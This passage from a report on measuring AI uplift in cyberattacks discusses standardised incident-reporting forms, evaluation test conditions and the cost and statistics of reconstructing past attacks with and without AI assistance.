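This remedy would take the least effort, since investigators already collect some of these facts. But a company has more urgent work during an emergency than filling in a form, and its lawyers may not want to publish the answers. The form would need to allow "unknown" as an answer, or investigators would start guessing.

*AI Hacking Incidents* already uses standard grades for the evidence and standard labels for how much of the attack the AI ran, but it can't include facts that nobody published. A standard form for the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions would be almost empty if it were filled in from the government's public statements. Standard fields also don't make judgements accurate, because analysts who use the same definition of "enabled" can still miss 40% of enabled attacks and wrongly flag 20%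 of the others.

Evaluators would also need to standardise their tests. Aguirre and colleagues recommend common benchmarks for uplift. Test conditions matter too, since a model can score much higher if the tester lets it work for longer. When AISI estimates task length, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare results over time, but it allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks.

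### Reconstructing past attacks

The most direct remedy is to rebuild a past victim's network and ask people with skills like the attacker's to repeat the attack, half with the AI he used and half without it. The costing exercise at Google was a paper version of this. A real reconstruction would measure how often people succeed and how long they take, rather than rely on experts' guesses.

Reconstructing an incident this way would be expensive. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30% of participants would succeed without AI and 50% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 93 people in each group. If each of the 186 worked for 40 hours at $50 an hour, their pay would total $372,000, not including the cost of building the network. Researchers would therefore probably reconstruct only a few incidents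 that represent common kinds of attack.

They could use the results to estimate analysts' error rates. A trial doesn't reveal which individual successes needed AI, but if AI never hinders anyone, the success rates show what share of them did. Suppose AI was necessary for 80% of novices' successes and 10% of experts'. Researchers show analysts the logs of these successes but not the results of the trial, and the analysts flag 52% of the novices' and 24% of the experts'. If the analysts make mistakes at the same rates for both groups, only one pair of rates fits: they recognise 60% of enabled attacks and wrongly flag 20% of the others. For novices, that gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%, and for experts, 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. (These figures are invented.)

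The assumption that error rates are equal across skill levels may be wrong. Analysts who treat low skill as a sign that AI was necessary will flag too many novices and miss experts who needed it. Researchers could check this by adding groups with different skill levels, but each group would make the trial more expensive.

Volunteers in a reconstruction may also lack the original attacker's patience or contacts, and they may have read about how he did it. The provider may have withdrawn the model or changed its safeguards. Even a faithful reconstruction would only give the success rate of people like him and wouldn't show what he himself would have done. Real incidents also tend to leave patchier logs than trials do, so analysts who did well on reconstructions might do much worse on the attacks that evaluators want to count.
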